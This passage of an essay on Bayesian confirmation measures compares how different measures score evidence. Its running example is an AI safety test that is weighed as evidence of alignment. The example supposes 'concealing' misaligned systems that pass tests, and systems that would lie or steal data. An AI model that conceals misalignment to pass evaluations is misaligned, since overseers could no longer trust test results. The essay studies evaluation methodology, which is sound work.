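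D and the likelihood ratio have no such conversion. In the earlier table of four cases, a cutoff of 0.3 on D would count case 2 (0.33) as strong evidence but not case 4 (0.28). A cutoff of 10 on the likelihood ratio would count case 4 (21) but not case 2 (5.2).

Some arguments add or multiply scores, so they depend on more than the order of the scores. Such an argument can hold for one measure and fail for an ordinally equivalent one. For example, the cube of D ranks every pair of cases exactly as D does, but when D falls by half, its cube falls to an eighth of its previous value.

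### Fitelson's survey

Fitelson checked whether seven well-known arguments hold under D, R, L and Carnap's covariance measure. For each argument discussed below, the table shows the assumption about confirmation that it needs and which of the four measures it holds under.

| Argument | Assumption it needs | D | R | L | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenkrantz on irrelevant conjunction | Adding an irrelevant claim X to H multiplies the support by P(X given H) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
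| Earman on irrelevant conjunction | Adding an irrelevant claim lowers the support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eells on grue | If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the one with the higher prior gains more support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Horwich on ravens and varied evidence | Evidence that gives a hypothesis a higher posterior supports it more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gillies on the Popper–Miller argument | The support for H is the sum of the support for two parts of H | Yes | No | No | Yes |

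Roger Rosenkrantz and John Earman were responding to the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If a hypothesis entails the evidence, then so does the hypothesis combined with any other claim, and the evidence confirms the combination too. *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel 2013) quotes Clark Glymour's 1980 complaint that an effect that confirms quantum mechanics also confirms its conjunction with the claim that the president of a certain church is infallible. Bayesians can at least reply that the effect does not confirm the claim about the church president by itself, since support for a conjunction need not pass to each of its parts. Earman added that the conjunction gets less support than quantum mechanics alone. Rosenkrantz gave the amount as P(X | H) times the support for H, where H is the original hypothesis and X is the added claim.

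Ellery Eells dealt with Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. An object is grue if someone observes it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Eells's solution requires the green hypothesis to get more support because its prior is higher. Suppose the priors are 0.5 for green and 0.001 for grue, and that the evidence had a probability of 0.6. D is then 0.33 for green and 0.0007 for grue, and the likelihood ratios are 5 and 1.7, but R is 1.67 for both. (None of this explains why grue should have the lower prior, which was a large part of Goodman's question.)

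Paul Horwich's arguments compare two pieces of evidence for one hypothesis. A black raven seems to support "all ravens are black", but so does a white shoe, because the hypothesis is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". Horwich replied that the shoe supports it far less. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, one object in 1,000 is a raven, nine in ten objects are not black, and half of all ravens would be non-black if the hypothesis were false. Picking an object at random and finding a black raven raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.667, while finding a non-black non-raven raises it only to 0.50014. The raven scores higher on D, R and L. But covariance is 0.000125 for both, because it equals D times the probability of the evidence, and non-black non-ravens are about 1,200 times as common as black ravens.

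He defended varied evidence in a similar way. Rival theories tend to make a varied set of results improbable, so observing one gives the favoured theory a higher posterior than a narrow set would. Covariance can reverse this ranking when the varied results are improbable even if the theory is true. For example, a theory might have a prior of 0.5. If a narrow set of results has a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false, the posterior is 0.67 and the covariance is 0.1. For a varied set with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the posterior is 0.8 but the covariance is 0.04.

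Donald Gillies was defending a claim that Karl Popper and David Miller made in 1983, that evidence never gives a hypothesis any inductive support. Any hypothesis H is equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not-E", and E entails the first. Popper and Miller took the second to contain everything in H that goes beyond the evidence, and E lowers its probability in all but extreme cases. In the running example, a pass raises the probability of "aligned or passes" from 0.76 to 1 and lowers that of "aligned or fails" from 0.84 to 0.789. The rise of 0.240 minus the fall of 0.051 equals the 0.189 that D assigns to the pass, so it can look as if all the support comes from deductive entailment and the evidence counts against the rest of the hypothesis.

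On R and L, the scores for the two parts don't add up to the score for alignment. With natural logarithms, R gives alignment 0.27, but the parts' scores sum to 0.21. L gives the first part an infinite score. A Bayesian who prefers D can accept the sum and still reject the conclusion by denying that "aligned or fails" is the part of the alignment claim that goes beyond the test.

### The card example in full

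A deck of cards is enough to prove that the measures disagree about irrelevant conjunction. Someone draws a card from a standard deck and reports that it is black. Let E be that report, H the hypothesis that the card is a spade, and X the claim that a fair coin tossed in another room landed heads. X is independent of the card, so P(X | H) is 1/2.

If the card is a spade, it is certainly black, so "spade and black" is the same claim as "spade". The posterior is therefore P(H)/P(E), and

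D(H, E) = P(H)/P(E) − P(H) = P(H) × (1/P(E) − 1)

"Spade and heads" also entails that the card is black, so the same reasoning gives

D(H and X, E) = P(H and X) × (1/P(E) − 1)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives P(H and X)/P(H), which is P(X | H), as Rosenkrantz found. The result also holds for covariance, because covariance multiplies both scores by P(E). Earman's weaker claim follows whenever P(X | H) is less than 1.

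| | Spade | Spade and heads | Second score divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Posterior | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| D | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Covariance | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
| R (logged) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| L | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

R doesn't change, since P(E | H)/P(E) is 1 divided by 1/2 in both columns. L can change only through the probability of a black card if the hypothesis is false. If "spade" is false, the card is one of 39 others, of which 13 are black, so that probability is 1/3. "Spade and heads" is also false when the card is a spade and the coin lands tails. The card is black in all of those cases, so including them raises the probability to 3/7. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 7/3, as Earman's argument requires, but its logarithm doesn't drop by the half that Rosenkrantz's argument would require.

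Only the two arguments that do arithmetic with the scores hold on D but fail on L. Horwich's arguments, which compare evidence for a single hypothesis, hold on D, R and L. The arguments that compare different hypotheses hold on D and L but not on R. Testers make Horwich's kind of comparison when they say that one pass is better evidence of alignment than another, starting from the same prior, and Earman's kind when they say that a pass supports alignment more than it supports some other hypothesis.

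### Fitelson's conclusion and the objections to R

D supports every argument in the table, but it would be odd to choose a measure for that reason, since most Bayesians would be glad to see Gillies's argument fail. Fitelson held that there are compelling reasons to prefer D to R, but he had found none in the literature for preferring D to L.

Critics say R's main defect is deductive insensitivity. R gives the same score to all hypotheses that entail the evidence, however much irrelevant content they include. A defender of R therefore cannot tell Glymour that the conjunction about the church president gets less support than quantum mechanics does. R can also give proof and partial support the same score, as it did for the jack and the face card.

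A second objection works like Sober's example. Suppose that evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.9 and another from 0.00009 to 0.0009. R is 10 for both, but the first seems to have gained much more support. D is higher for the first (0.81 against 0.00081), and so is the likelihood ratio (91 against 10). Fitelson does not trust this "unintuitive confirmation" example. An obvious problem is that only the first hypothesis ends up probable, so people who think it got more support may be reacting to its final probability and not to how far the evidence moved it.

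The objection from deductive insensitivity is stronger, but it assumes that irrelevant additions dilute support, and Steel notes that Peter Milne and Patrick Maher do not share that intuition. Milne argued that evidence entailed by two theories cannot discriminate between them, so it must support them equally. Steel replies that this depends on what "discriminate" means. If it means confirming one theory while disconfirming the other, evidence that does not discriminate between two theories may still confirm them to different degrees. If it means confirming them to different degrees, Milne has assumed his conclusion. If it means standing in different logical or probabilistic relations to them, the report of a black card does discriminate between "spade" and "spade and heads", because their posterior probabilities differ.

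Steel also points out that the problem can't come up in most statistical work. An archaeologist who wants to know when people abandoned a site compares hypotheses such as "3,000 years ago" and "3,001 years ago". These exclude one another and assign different values to the same quantity, so none of them is another with an irrelevant claim added. Similarly, the three hypotheses in the running example, "aligned", "openly misaligned" and "concealing", are different answers to one question. So a tester who compares only these three can't use irrelevant conjunction as a reason to reject R. The objection matters again if someone compares alignment with a weaker claim that it entails, such as that the system will behave well in situations like the tested ones.

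### Brössel's extension

Fitelson's survey left open the possibility that all the arguments worth keeping are valid under a single measure. Brössel showed in 2013 that no measure can validate them all if they include two arguments that Fitelson had not considered. He tested nine measures against six requirements, each drawn from a published argument or a natural extension of one.

The first two requirements concern irrelevant conjunction. Earman's covers hypotheses that entail the evidence. James Hawthorne and Fitelson's covers any hypothesis that the evidence confirms, as long as the added claim doesn't change how probable the evidence is. The third requires that an irrelevant addition also weaken disconfirmation. The fourth is the assumption behind Horwich's argument about ravens. The fifth and sixth are called Logicality and Continuity.

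| Requirement | D | R | L | KO | Z | Covariance | S | N | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant conjunction (Earman) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant conjunction (Hawthorne and Fitelson) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant conjunction, disconfirmation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher posterior, more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
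| Logicality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

D, L and KO each meet five of the six requirements. Z fails Continuity and the third requirement, though the third is open to dispute. In the running example, a pass lowers the probability of open misalignment from 0.3 to 0.079. If we add the irrelevant claim that a coin landed heads, a pass lowers the probability of "openly misaligned and heads" from 0.15 to 0.039. D then moves from −0.22 to −0.11 and the likelihood ratio from 0.20 to 0.23, both closer to neutral, while Z stays at −0.74.

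Brössel's third requirement treats the weakening as correct, because an irrelevant addition should weaken disconfirmation just as it weakens confirmation. Crupi and Tentori (2010) see the weakening as a new and more troublesome paradox, and propose to solve it by choosing the right measure. Their worry seems reasonable, since adding a claim about a coin toss to a theory shouldn't soften the evidence against it. But dropping the requirement would not rescue Z or any other measure, because no column of the table has "yes" in both of the last two rows.

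### Why Logicality and Continuity conflict

Logicality requires that a hypothesis get the highest possible score if the evidence entails it and the lowest if the evidence refutes it. Like the earlier argument for Z, it is based on the idea that confirmation should extend deductive logic.

Continuity comes from Franz Huber's 2005 paper on what confirmation is for. Huber thinks we want theories that are both true and informative, and that these aims conflict. "It will rain or it won't" is certain to be true but gives no information about the weather. He measures how informative a hypothesis is by 1 − P(H), the prior probability that it is false, so a claim that rules out more possibilities is more informative. Continuity requires a measure to score the more informative of two hypotheses higher whenever their posteriors are close enough. How close they must be may depend on how much more informative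 that hypothesis is. Huber showed that measures that satisfy Continuity and some further conditions eventually lead a person to the most informative of the true theories.

One case shows that no measure can satisfy both. The evidence is that a card is the jack of spades, and the hypotheses to compare are that the card is a jack and that it is black.

1. The evidence entails both hypotheses. By Logicality, each gets the maximum score, so their scores are equal.
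2. The prior of "jack" is 1/13 and that of "black" is 1/2. So "jack" is more informative, by 12/13 to 1/2.
3. Both posteriors are 1. They don't differ at all, so they are close enough on any standard of closeness.
4. By Continuity, "jack" must get a higher score than "black". This contradicts the first step.

The argument uses no formula for confirmation, so it also applies to measures nobody has proposed yet. D satisfies Continuity rather than Logicality, giving 0.92 for "jack" and 0.5 for "black". Z gives 1 for both and L gives both an infinite score, as Logicality requires.

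Brössel concludes that someone who believes in a single correct measure and wants to keep as many of the arguments as possible can either choose D and stop treating confirmation as an extension of logic, or choose L (or KO) and give up Huber's reason for seeking well-confirmed theories. Either way, they must explain why the argument they gave up was not worth keeping.

### Relying on what the measures agree about

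Hájek and Joyce's survey article *Confirmation* describes several responses to the abundance of measures. One is to assert only what holds on every reasonable measure. Such a claim is possible for the harder test mentioned earlier, which openly misaligned systems pass 10% of the time instead of 20%, because all the main measures count a pass on it as stronger evidence.

That claim also holds when the prior changes. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) gives a condition under which all Bayesians, whatever their priors, agree that one result supports a hypothesis over a rival at least as much as another result does. Where each side is made up of several simple hypotheses, the condition requires comparing likelihood ratios for every pair with one member from each side. A pass on the harder test favours "aligned" over "openly misaligned" by 10 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the easier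 test, and neither test distinguishes "aligned" from "concealing", so the harder test does at least as well on every pair. Testers who disagree about how common concealing systems are will therefore still agree that the harder test is at least as good.

Such agreement is fragile. If one test mostly catches systems that would lie and another mostly catches systems that would steal data, which pass is better evidence of alignment depends on which fault the tester thinks more likely. Asserting only what every reasonable measure supports also requires deciding which measures are reasonable. If R counts as reasonable, one can't even say that the black card supports "spade" more than "spade and heads".

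A more thorough version of this policy avoids degrees of confirmation altogether. For example, Steel suggests that one might defend the use of varied evidence by showing that it brings people with different priors to agree, which involves no measure. But he doesn't think a Bayesian can be indifferent to measures in every context, since any rule about what an experimenter may leave unrecorded excludes some measures.

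### Defending one measure

Others respond by looking for conditions that eliminate all the measures but one. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, argue that several symmetries a measure might have don't hold in general. Under one of these, E supports H exactly as strongly as not-E counts against it. Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is not the seven of spades lowers the probability that it is black only from 0.5 to 0.49. The two pieces of evidence clearly differ in strength, but S scores them 0.51 and −0.51, and N, M and the covariance measure also give them scores of equal size and opposite sign.

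This is another reason not to use those four measures for incremental confirmation. It doesn't decide between D and L, because both give the seven of spades a much larger score. Hájek and Joyce report that Eells and Fitelson settle on L by appealing to further formal conditions. Someone who accepts Continuity will want to know why those conditions matter more than Huber's, and Brössel's result means that anyone defending a measure must answer a similar question.

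### Accepting several notions of support

Joyce, a pluralist, holds that the measures capture different, equally legitimate relations between evidence and hypothesis, rather than giving competing answers to one question. He and Hájek illustrate this with a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. Ellen is a resident chosen at random, and the hypothesis is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist raises its probability from 0.992 to 1, and so does learning that she is a Catholic. D is therefore 0.008 for each, and R, L and Z also give them equal scores.

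S gives very different results. If Ellen is not a Baptist, the probability that she is not a Buddhist is only 0.2, so S for "Baptist" is 0.8. If she is not a Catholic, that probability is still about 0.992, so S for "Catholic" is 0.008. Hájek and Joyce say the measures don't conflict here. D compares the hypothesis's probability after learning the evidence with its present probability, while S measures how much the present probability depends on whether the evidence is true. They call the first relation incremental and the second probative. Each relation can be expressed with probabilities or odds, and as a ratio or a difference, which already makes eight measures.

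Brössel finds pluralism attractive, and cites Carnap's remark that scientists have often argued fiercely over rival definitions before realising that they were defining different things. But he argues that pluralists must show that a good theory of confirmation needs more than one notion, each reflecting an important aspect of scientific reasoning, and must give criteria for rejecting measures that reflect nothing important. Otherwise pluralism would allow any formula that goes up when evidence is favourable.

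Steel's restricted pluralism partly addresses the second task. He proposes that two results confirm H equally if learning one instead of the other could not change any decision that depends on H. A Bayesian's decisions depend on the evidence only through the posterior, so this principle supports the earlier requirement that equal posteriors get equal scores. D, R and L are among the measures that meet this requirement, and Steel thinks different ones may suit different purposes.

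His argument assumes that the tester is practically certain of the evidence. In the earlier example of a test with erratic scoring, a pass led to the same posterior as in the running example, 0.789, but a fail left the probability of alignment at 0.584 instead of zero. Suppose poor records leave a tester only 90% sure that the system passed. Averaged over a pass and a fail, the probability of alignment is 0.71 for the original test and 0.77 for the erratic one. Which test was used now makes a difference to decisions, and S is the measure that distinguishes the two passes, because it takes account of what a fail would have meant. Steel replies that a result still in serious doubt isn't yet evidence. He also reports that Joyce agrees S is inadequate for incremental confirmation, and defends it only as a measure of how far a belief rests on evidence one already accepts.

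For Brössel's first task, D and L have the best claim to separate roles, since D was used earlier for expected harm and L for how well a test discriminates. *Channels' Confirmation and Predictions' Confirmation* (2020) similarly uses one measure for the quality of a test, such as a medical test, and another for the quality of predictions based on it. The first behaves like the likelihood ratio and the second like the rate of correct predictions. That rate can be high just because the predicted condition is common, even if the test contributed little, so the second measure seems closer to absolute confirmation than to incremental support.

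On a pluralist view, anyone who calls a pass strong evidence should say which confirmation relation they mean before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a developer could cite the likelihood ratio when a pass barely changes the probability of alignment, and the difference measure D when the test is poor at telling aligned systems from misaligned ones.

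## One passed test, scored from different priors and set against a failure

Suppose three people assess an AI system before it takes a safety test, which it then passes. Before the test, a sceptic puts the probability that the system is aligned at 0.01, an undecided assessor at 0.5, and an optimist at 0.95. All three agree that an aligned system always passes the test and a misaligned one passes 4% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.04, or 25.

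| Assessor | Prior | Posterior | D | R | Z | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.19 | 20.2 | 0.19 | 25 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.46 | 1.92 | 0.92 | 25 |
| Optimist | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 25 |

The pass counts most for the sceptic under R, for the undecided assessor under D and for the optimist under Z. It counts equally for all three under the likelihood ratio and under KO, which is 0.92 whatever the prior.

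### How the prior enters each measure

R is the probability of a pass if the system is aligned, divided by the overall probability of a pass. The sceptic expected a failure, and on her figures the overall probability of a pass was only 0.0496, so R is 1 divided by 0.0496, or 20.2. The optimist already expected a pass, with a probability of 0.952, so his R is barely above 1.

Z depends on the same overall probability, but in the opposite direction. A pass multiplies the probability of misalignment by 0.04 divided by the overall probability of a pass. For the optimist this factor is 0.042, so the pass removes 96% of his doubt. For the sceptic it is 0.81, so the pass removes only 19% of hers. If we divide R by 1 − Z, the overall probability cancels and only the likelihood ratio is left:

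R / (1 − Z) = (1 / P(pass)) / (0.04 / P(pass)) = 25

D is small for both the optimist and the sceptic. The optimist's probability could rise by at most 0.05. The sceptic's had more room to rise, but multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 25 still leaves them at about 1 to 4. D is larger for someone undecided, but its maximum is not necessarily near a prior of 0.5. For this test the maximum is at a prior of 1/6, which a pass raises to 5/6. For a likelihood ratio r, it is at a prior of 1/(1 + √r), which is close to 0.5 only when the evidence is very weak.

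The three assessors get the same likelihood ratio only because they agree on the false-pass rate. As in the running example, that rate depends partly on how common they think concealing systems are.

### Whether strength should depend on the prior

Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, argues that it should not. He could see nothing that could matter to the weight of the evidence in a trial except how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. He also assumes that the posterior depends only on the prior and the weight of the evidence. He derives from these two assumptions that the weight must increase with the likelihood ratio.

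Nozick's N shows why Good needs the second assumption. N uses only the two likelihoods, so it meets the first assumption. But N is 0.095 both for a test that 10% of aligned and 0.5% of misaligned systems pass and for a test that 95% of aligned and 85.5% of misaligned systems pass. Passing the first test raises the probability that a system is aligned from 0.5 to 0.95, while passing the second raises it from 0.5 to only 0.53, so the prior and N together don't determine the posterior.

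Good also objects to D directly. D is 1/4 when a probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and when it rises from 3/4 to 1, and it would be 1/4 for a rise from 0.9 to 1.15, which is impossible. He thinks the degree of support is entirely different in the three cases. He thinks a similar objection applies to R. (A factor of 1.5 takes 1/2 to 3/4 and 2/3 to 1, and would take 0.9 to 1.35.) The impossible case seems less damaging than Good suggests, because it shows that the largest possible score depends on the prior, which a defender of D already accepts. The other two cases raise the same question as the die example, whether proof must always score higher than evidence that falls short of proof.

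Good comes close to assuming his conclusion when he makes his first assumption. Someone who wants to know how far a pass moved the sceptic will not agree that the sceptic's prior is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on inductive logic uses "support" to mean the posterior, and treats it as unavoidable that the support for a hypothesis depends partly on its prior. This doesn't contradict Good, who is asking what the evidence contributed.

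There is a stronger practical case for a measure that leaves the prior out. Good points out that it's often unclear what the prior in a trial should be. The accused's initial probability of guilt is far lower if we treat them as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. Any score that depends on the prior has this problem. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that evidence multiplies the odds by the same number whatever the starting odds. A tester can therefore publish a likelihood ratio of 25 and let the sceptic and the optimist work out their own posteriors and values of D. If the tester published only a D of 0.46, it would be correct for the undecided assessor and wrong for the other two.

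### What counts as "strong"

Statisticians have published scales that describe the strength of evidence in words, based on the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis covers several possibilities, one averages the probability of the data over them, as in the running example with its two kinds of misaligned system. When the second hypothesis is the negation of the first, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio in the sense used here.

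Harold Jeffreys devised the best-known scale. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge, 2022) lists Jeffreys's boundaries as about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. They divide evidence into five grades, from worth only a "bare mention" through "substantial", "strong" and "very strong" to "decisive". Kass and Raftery raised the start of "strong" to 20 and of "very strong" to 150.

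Good measured weight of evidence with a unit instead of a set of grades. Turing had called a factor of ten in the odds a "ban". A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive, much as a decibel is roughly the smallest difference in loudness they can hear. Each of Jeffreys's grades below "decisive" is five decibans wide.

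| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | Bare mention | Bare mention |
| 5 | 7 | Substantial | Positive |
| 15 | 12 | Strong | Positive |
| 25 | 14 | Strong | Strong |
| 50 | 17 | Very strong | Strong |
| 120 | 21 | Decisive | Strong |
| 200 | 23 | Decisive | Very strong |

A pass with a likelihood ratio of 25 is strong evidence on both scales, but it falls just short of "strong" on Richard Royall's. According to Dudbridge, Royall set his grades by imagining draws from an urn that holds either only black balls or half black and half white. Each black ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn is all black. Royall considered three black balls "fairly strong" evidence and five "strong", which correspond to likelihood ratios of 8 and 32.

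These boundaries have little justification. Kass and Raftery base theirs on experience and call the categories a rough description of scientific standards, not a calibration. They cite Ian Evett's view that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive in a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and asks whether equal Bayes factors in very different contexts represent equally strong evidence.

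*Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) tries to derive a scale for the likelihood ratio instead of basing it on personal experience. A small piece of evidence moves a probability most when the probability is 0.5, and this effect falls fastest at about 0.79, which the paper takes as the boundary between weaker and stronger belief. A Bayes factor of 3.73 is just enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to that boundary, so it counts as one unit of evidence, and the pass is worth about 2.4 units. But the derivation starts from even odds, so the scale depends on a particular prior. The same factor takes the sceptic only from 0.01 to 0.036.

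One interpretation of the thresholds needs no prior for alignment. Good credits Turing with the theorem that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. So, averaged over the kinds of misaligned system, a result that favours alignment by a factor of 20 or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. If such results were more common, they alone would push the average above 1. Kass and Raftery's threshold of 20 for "strong" evidence therefore limits how often misaligned systems can produce misleading evidence of that strength. Whether 1 in 20 is low enough depends on what is at stake.

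Even with an agreed threshold, the verdict can depend on how one weights the versions of a rival hypothesis. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) shows this for process tracing, a method for testing causal explanations of individual cases. In its example, twelve observations favour a theory by a factor of 20.67 when all versions of the rival have equal weight, but by only 2.73 in the worst case. The paper's standard is a factor of at least 20 with equal weights and more than 1 in the worst case.

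There seems to be no accepted scale of this kind for D, R or Z. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) measures evidence with R, under the name "relative belief ratio", and rejects any such scale. In one of its examples R is 1,000, well into Jeffreys's "decisive" range, but the posterior is too low to suggest by itself that the evidence was favourable. Something similar happens if one of a million people committed a crime and a trace at the scene narrows the suspects to 1,000. Each suspect's probability of guilt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is about 1,001, so Jeffreys's own use of his scale has the same problem. Perhaps the problem is only that "decisive" is a bad word for a change in probability, since it sounds like a description of the posterior.

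A cutoff on the likelihood ratio can't be converted into a single cutoff on D, because the equivalent D depends on the prior. Jeffreys's threshold of 10 would become a D of 0.08 for the sceptic, 0.41 for the undecided assessor and 0.04 for the optimist. A single cutoff for everyone would have odd effects. If strong evidence required a D of at least 0.1, nothing could be strong evidence for the optimist, not even a proof of alignment. If it required an R of at least 10, nothing could be strong evidence for anyone with a prior above 0.1. A cutoff of 0.9 on Z would require a likelihood ratio of about 10.5 from the optimist's prior and 901 from the sceptic's.

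The pass in the running example has a D of 0.189 and the sceptic's pass has a D of 0.192, so they are almost equally strong on that measure. But the first has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which deserves only a bare mention on Jeffreys's scale, while the second has a ratio of 25, which counts as strong. Anyone who relies on a published scale to call a pass strong evidence is therefore making a claim about its likelihood ratio.

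### Comparing two passes from the same prior

If the prior is fixed, the main measures give the same ranking of any two results that bear on the same hypothesis. D, R and Z then all rise whenever the posterior rises. So does the likelihood ratio, because it equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and KO rises with the likelihood ratio. All five measures therefore score one passed test above another exactly when it leads to a higher posterior.

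Measures that also depend on how common a pass is can rank tests differently. Suppose 10% of aligned systems and 0.5% of misaligned ones pass a hard test, while 95% and 9.5% pass an easy one. A pass gets these scores from a prior of 0.5:

| | Pass on the hard test | Pass on the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.952 | 0.909 |
| D | 0.452 | 0.409 |
| R | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 10 |
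| KO | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| Z | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| N | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| M | 0.048 | 0.428 |
| S | 0.477 | 0.857 |
| Covariance | 0.024 | 0.214 |

All five main measures give the pass on the hard test a higher score than the pass on the easy test, and the other four give it a lower score. On N, one of those four, the pass on the easy test scores nine times as high.

Nine in ten aligned systems fail the hard test, so the tester will usually see a failure, and a failure barely changes the probability of alignment. Before running either test, the undecided assessor should expect the hard one to move that probability up or down by 0.0475 on average, and the easy one by 0.4275. (These averages are exactly twice the covariance scores.) Someone with time for only one test would probably do better to run the easy one. But a pass on the hard test is stronger evidence of alignment than a pass on the easy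 one.

The sceptic and the optimist would agree with this ranking, because a higher likelihood ratio leads to a higher posterior from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. How much stronger the pass on the hard test is depends on the measure and, for D, on the prior. Its likelihood ratio is twice as high. Its D is nearly twice as high for the sceptic (0.158 against 0.082) but almost the same for the optimist (0.047 against 0.045).

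### A pass against a failure

An aligned system never fails the test with a likelihood ratio of 25, so a failure would prove that the system is misaligned. All three assessors would then assign zero probability to its being aligned. The table compares a pass and a failure for the undecided assessor, using natural logarithms for R and L.

| Measure | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.46 | −0.50 |
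| R (logged) | 0.65 | −∞ |
| L | 3.22 | −∞ |
| KO | 0.92 | −1 |
| Z | 0.92 | −1 |
| S | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| N | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| M | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Covariance | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The failure gets the lowest possible score on L, KO, Z and the logged R, whatever the prior. The likelihood ratio and the unlogged R are zero, and Brössel sets their logarithms to minus infinity in such cases. KO is (0 − 0.96)/(0 + 0.96), and Z is (0 − p)/p, where p is the prior, so both are −1. A pass never gets the highest possible score, because some misaligned systems pass too. These measures therefore preserve Popper's asymmetry between refuting a universal claim and proving one.

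D for the failure is 0 − p, the negative of the prior. It is −0.95 for the optimist but only −0.01 for the sceptic, because she had almost no confidence in alignment to lose.

On S, N, M and the covariance measure, the failure counts against alignment exactly as strongly as the pass counts for it. These measures showed the same symmetry earlier for the seven of spades. Eells and Fitelson call it evidence symmetry, and it holds for every test, including those that aligned systems sometimes fail. It follows quickly from the definitions:

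- Replacing E with not-E in the formula for S swaps its two terms, which reverses the sign.
- For N, the chance of failing is 1 minus the chance of passing under each hypothesis. So N for a failure is (1 − P(E | H)) − (1 − P(E | not-H)), which is −N for a pass.
- M works in the same way, with P(E) in place of P(E | not-H).
- The covariance measure is D times the probability of the result. Because the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, P(pass) × D(pass) + P(fail) × D(fail) = 0. The two products are the covariance scores, which must therefore be equal and opposite.

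Evidence symmetry can make a refutation look trivial. Crupi and colleagues note that when evidence refutes a hypothesis, M equals minus the probability of that evidence. The optimist gave a failure a probability of only 0.048, so a failure scores −0.048 on M, very close to the neutral value of zero, even though it takes his confidence from 0.95 to zero.

Eells and Fitelson also argue against evidence symmetry with an example about ravens. After years of research, some scientists are virtually certain that all ravens are black. Learning that another object is not a non-black raven would not surprise them and would confirm the hypothesis only minutely. Learning that the object *is* a non-black raven would greatly surprise them and refute the hypothesis. It seems clear that the second finding would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the first would be for it. The optimist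 is in a similar position, and for him D is 0.05 for a pass and −0.95 for a failure.

(Carnap knew that the covariance measure has this symmetry and counted it as a virtue. Eells and Fitelson suggest that he was thinking of it as a measure of how far hypothesis and evidence depend on each other, which is a different use.)

In the raven example, the refuting report is also the surprising one. For the sceptic, who expects a failure with probability 0.95, a failure is the conclusive result but a pass is the very surprising one. The equation for the covariance measure shows that D always gives the less probable result the score further from zero. The sceptic's D is 0.19 for a pass and −0.01 for a failure, which makes the pass about 19 times as strong as a refutation. L, KO and Z all make the failure stronger. The raven example counts against evidence symmetry, but it can't decide between these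 answers. Whether a failure is stronger evidence than a pass therefore depends on the choice of measure, even when the failure is conclusive.

### When aligned systems sometimes fail

The assumption that aligned systems always pass is unrealistic. If they instead fail 5% of the time, and misaligned systems still pass 4% of the time, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.04, or 23.75, for a pass and 0.05/0.96, or about 1/19, for a failure.

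| Measure | Result | Sceptic (0.01) | Undecided (0.5) | Optimist (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Pass | 0.183 | 0.460 | 0.048 |
| D | Failure | −0.009 | −0.450 | −0.453 |
| R (logged) | Pass | 2.96 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| R (logged) | Failure | −2.95 | −2.31 | −0.65 |
| Z | Pass | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Z | Failure | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.48 |
| L | Pass | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| L | Failure | −2.95 | −2.95 | −2.95 |

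The scores for a pass have barely changed, but a failure no longer gets an extreme score on any measure. The pass is now slightly stronger than the failure on both L and KO, with KO scores of 0.92 and −0.90. If both error rates are below one half, a pass is stronger than a failure on these measures exactly when aligned systems fail more often than misaligned systems pass. Each result is weaker evidence the more often it occurs in error, and here false failures are slightly more common than false passes. If aligned systems failed only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a failure would be 1/96, and the failure would be much stronger than the pass.

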